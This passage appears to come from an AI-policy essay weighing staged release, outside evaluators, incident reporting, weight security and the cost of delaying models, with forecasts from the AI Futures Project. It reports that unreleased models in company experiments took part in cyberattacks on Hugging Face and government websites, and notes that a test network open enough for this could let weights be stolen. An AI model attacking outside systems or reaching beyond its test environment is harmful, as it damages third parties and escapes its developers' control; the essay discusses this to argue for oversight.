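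Toh could point to recent events. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) blame badly designed experiments at AI companies that summer for cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved were not available to the public. The paper also cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. A count that large presumably includes many trivial incidents.

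Releasing these models to the public would not have prevented the attacks and might have caused more. The incidents support outside scrutiny of what companies do before release. Companies could allow that scrutiny and still turn customers away. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called companies' voluntary reports insufficient. He wants companies to be required to report incidents, investigators to have the power to examine serious ones, and a clearer view of how companies use models internally.

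The incidents also suggest a risk of theft. If a model under test can attack another company's website, its network has a route to the internet, and an intruder might be able to send the model's weights out the same way. Keeping a model in-house protects it less than the developer expects if the test systems are this open.

### Starting small and widening later

The best reason to start with a small group is that a developer can widen access later but can't take back stolen weights. OpenAI started this way in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing versions in stages so that people had time to assess each one. Staged access also allows some outside testing while the developer improves its security. The Navy gave up such testing when it hid the Mark 6 from its own fleet.

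Waiting can also cause permanent losses. If attackers break into a hospital while it waits for a better defensive tool, getting the tool later won't undo the attack. Stolen weights go out of date, so the argument for caution is stronger for a model with a long lead in a dangerous skill than for one that is slightly better at everything.

Outside testers are useful only if the developer acts on what they find. The physicist who visited Newport in 1939 identified the exploder's faults in a week, but the people who had ignored good testing practice remained in charge of the repairs. Amodei notes that a White House accord called for AI companies to admit outside evaluators, much as Anthropic has begun to do. If those evaluators can neither publish their findings nor delay a release, they could, like the physicist, identify faults without being able to ensure that they are fixed.

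### What does a six-week delay cost?

Lifland's estimate for the AI Futures Project is that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only 5 to 7 percent of the delay.

If the estimate is about right, Anthropic gained six weeks to better protect its weights and lost very little research. RogerDearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to safety work, which is a separate loss to capabilities research.

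The estimate is much less useful for judging what is lost by withholding a finished model from customers. It measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, but leaves out lost sales, undiscovered faults, the harm to defenders who go without the model, and how much the delay lowers the risk of theft. The developer can still use the model for research, and that research may even speed up, because chips that would have served customers are free for experiments. The models available to the public would then fall further behind those the company's staff can use.

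Keeping new models from the researchers themselves has a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to study the waiting period that Amodei proposed. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The wait repeats with each new AI model, while Anthropic's training delay happens once, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Lifland's estimate comes from the same forecasting model, so any mistake in that model would affect both sets of results.
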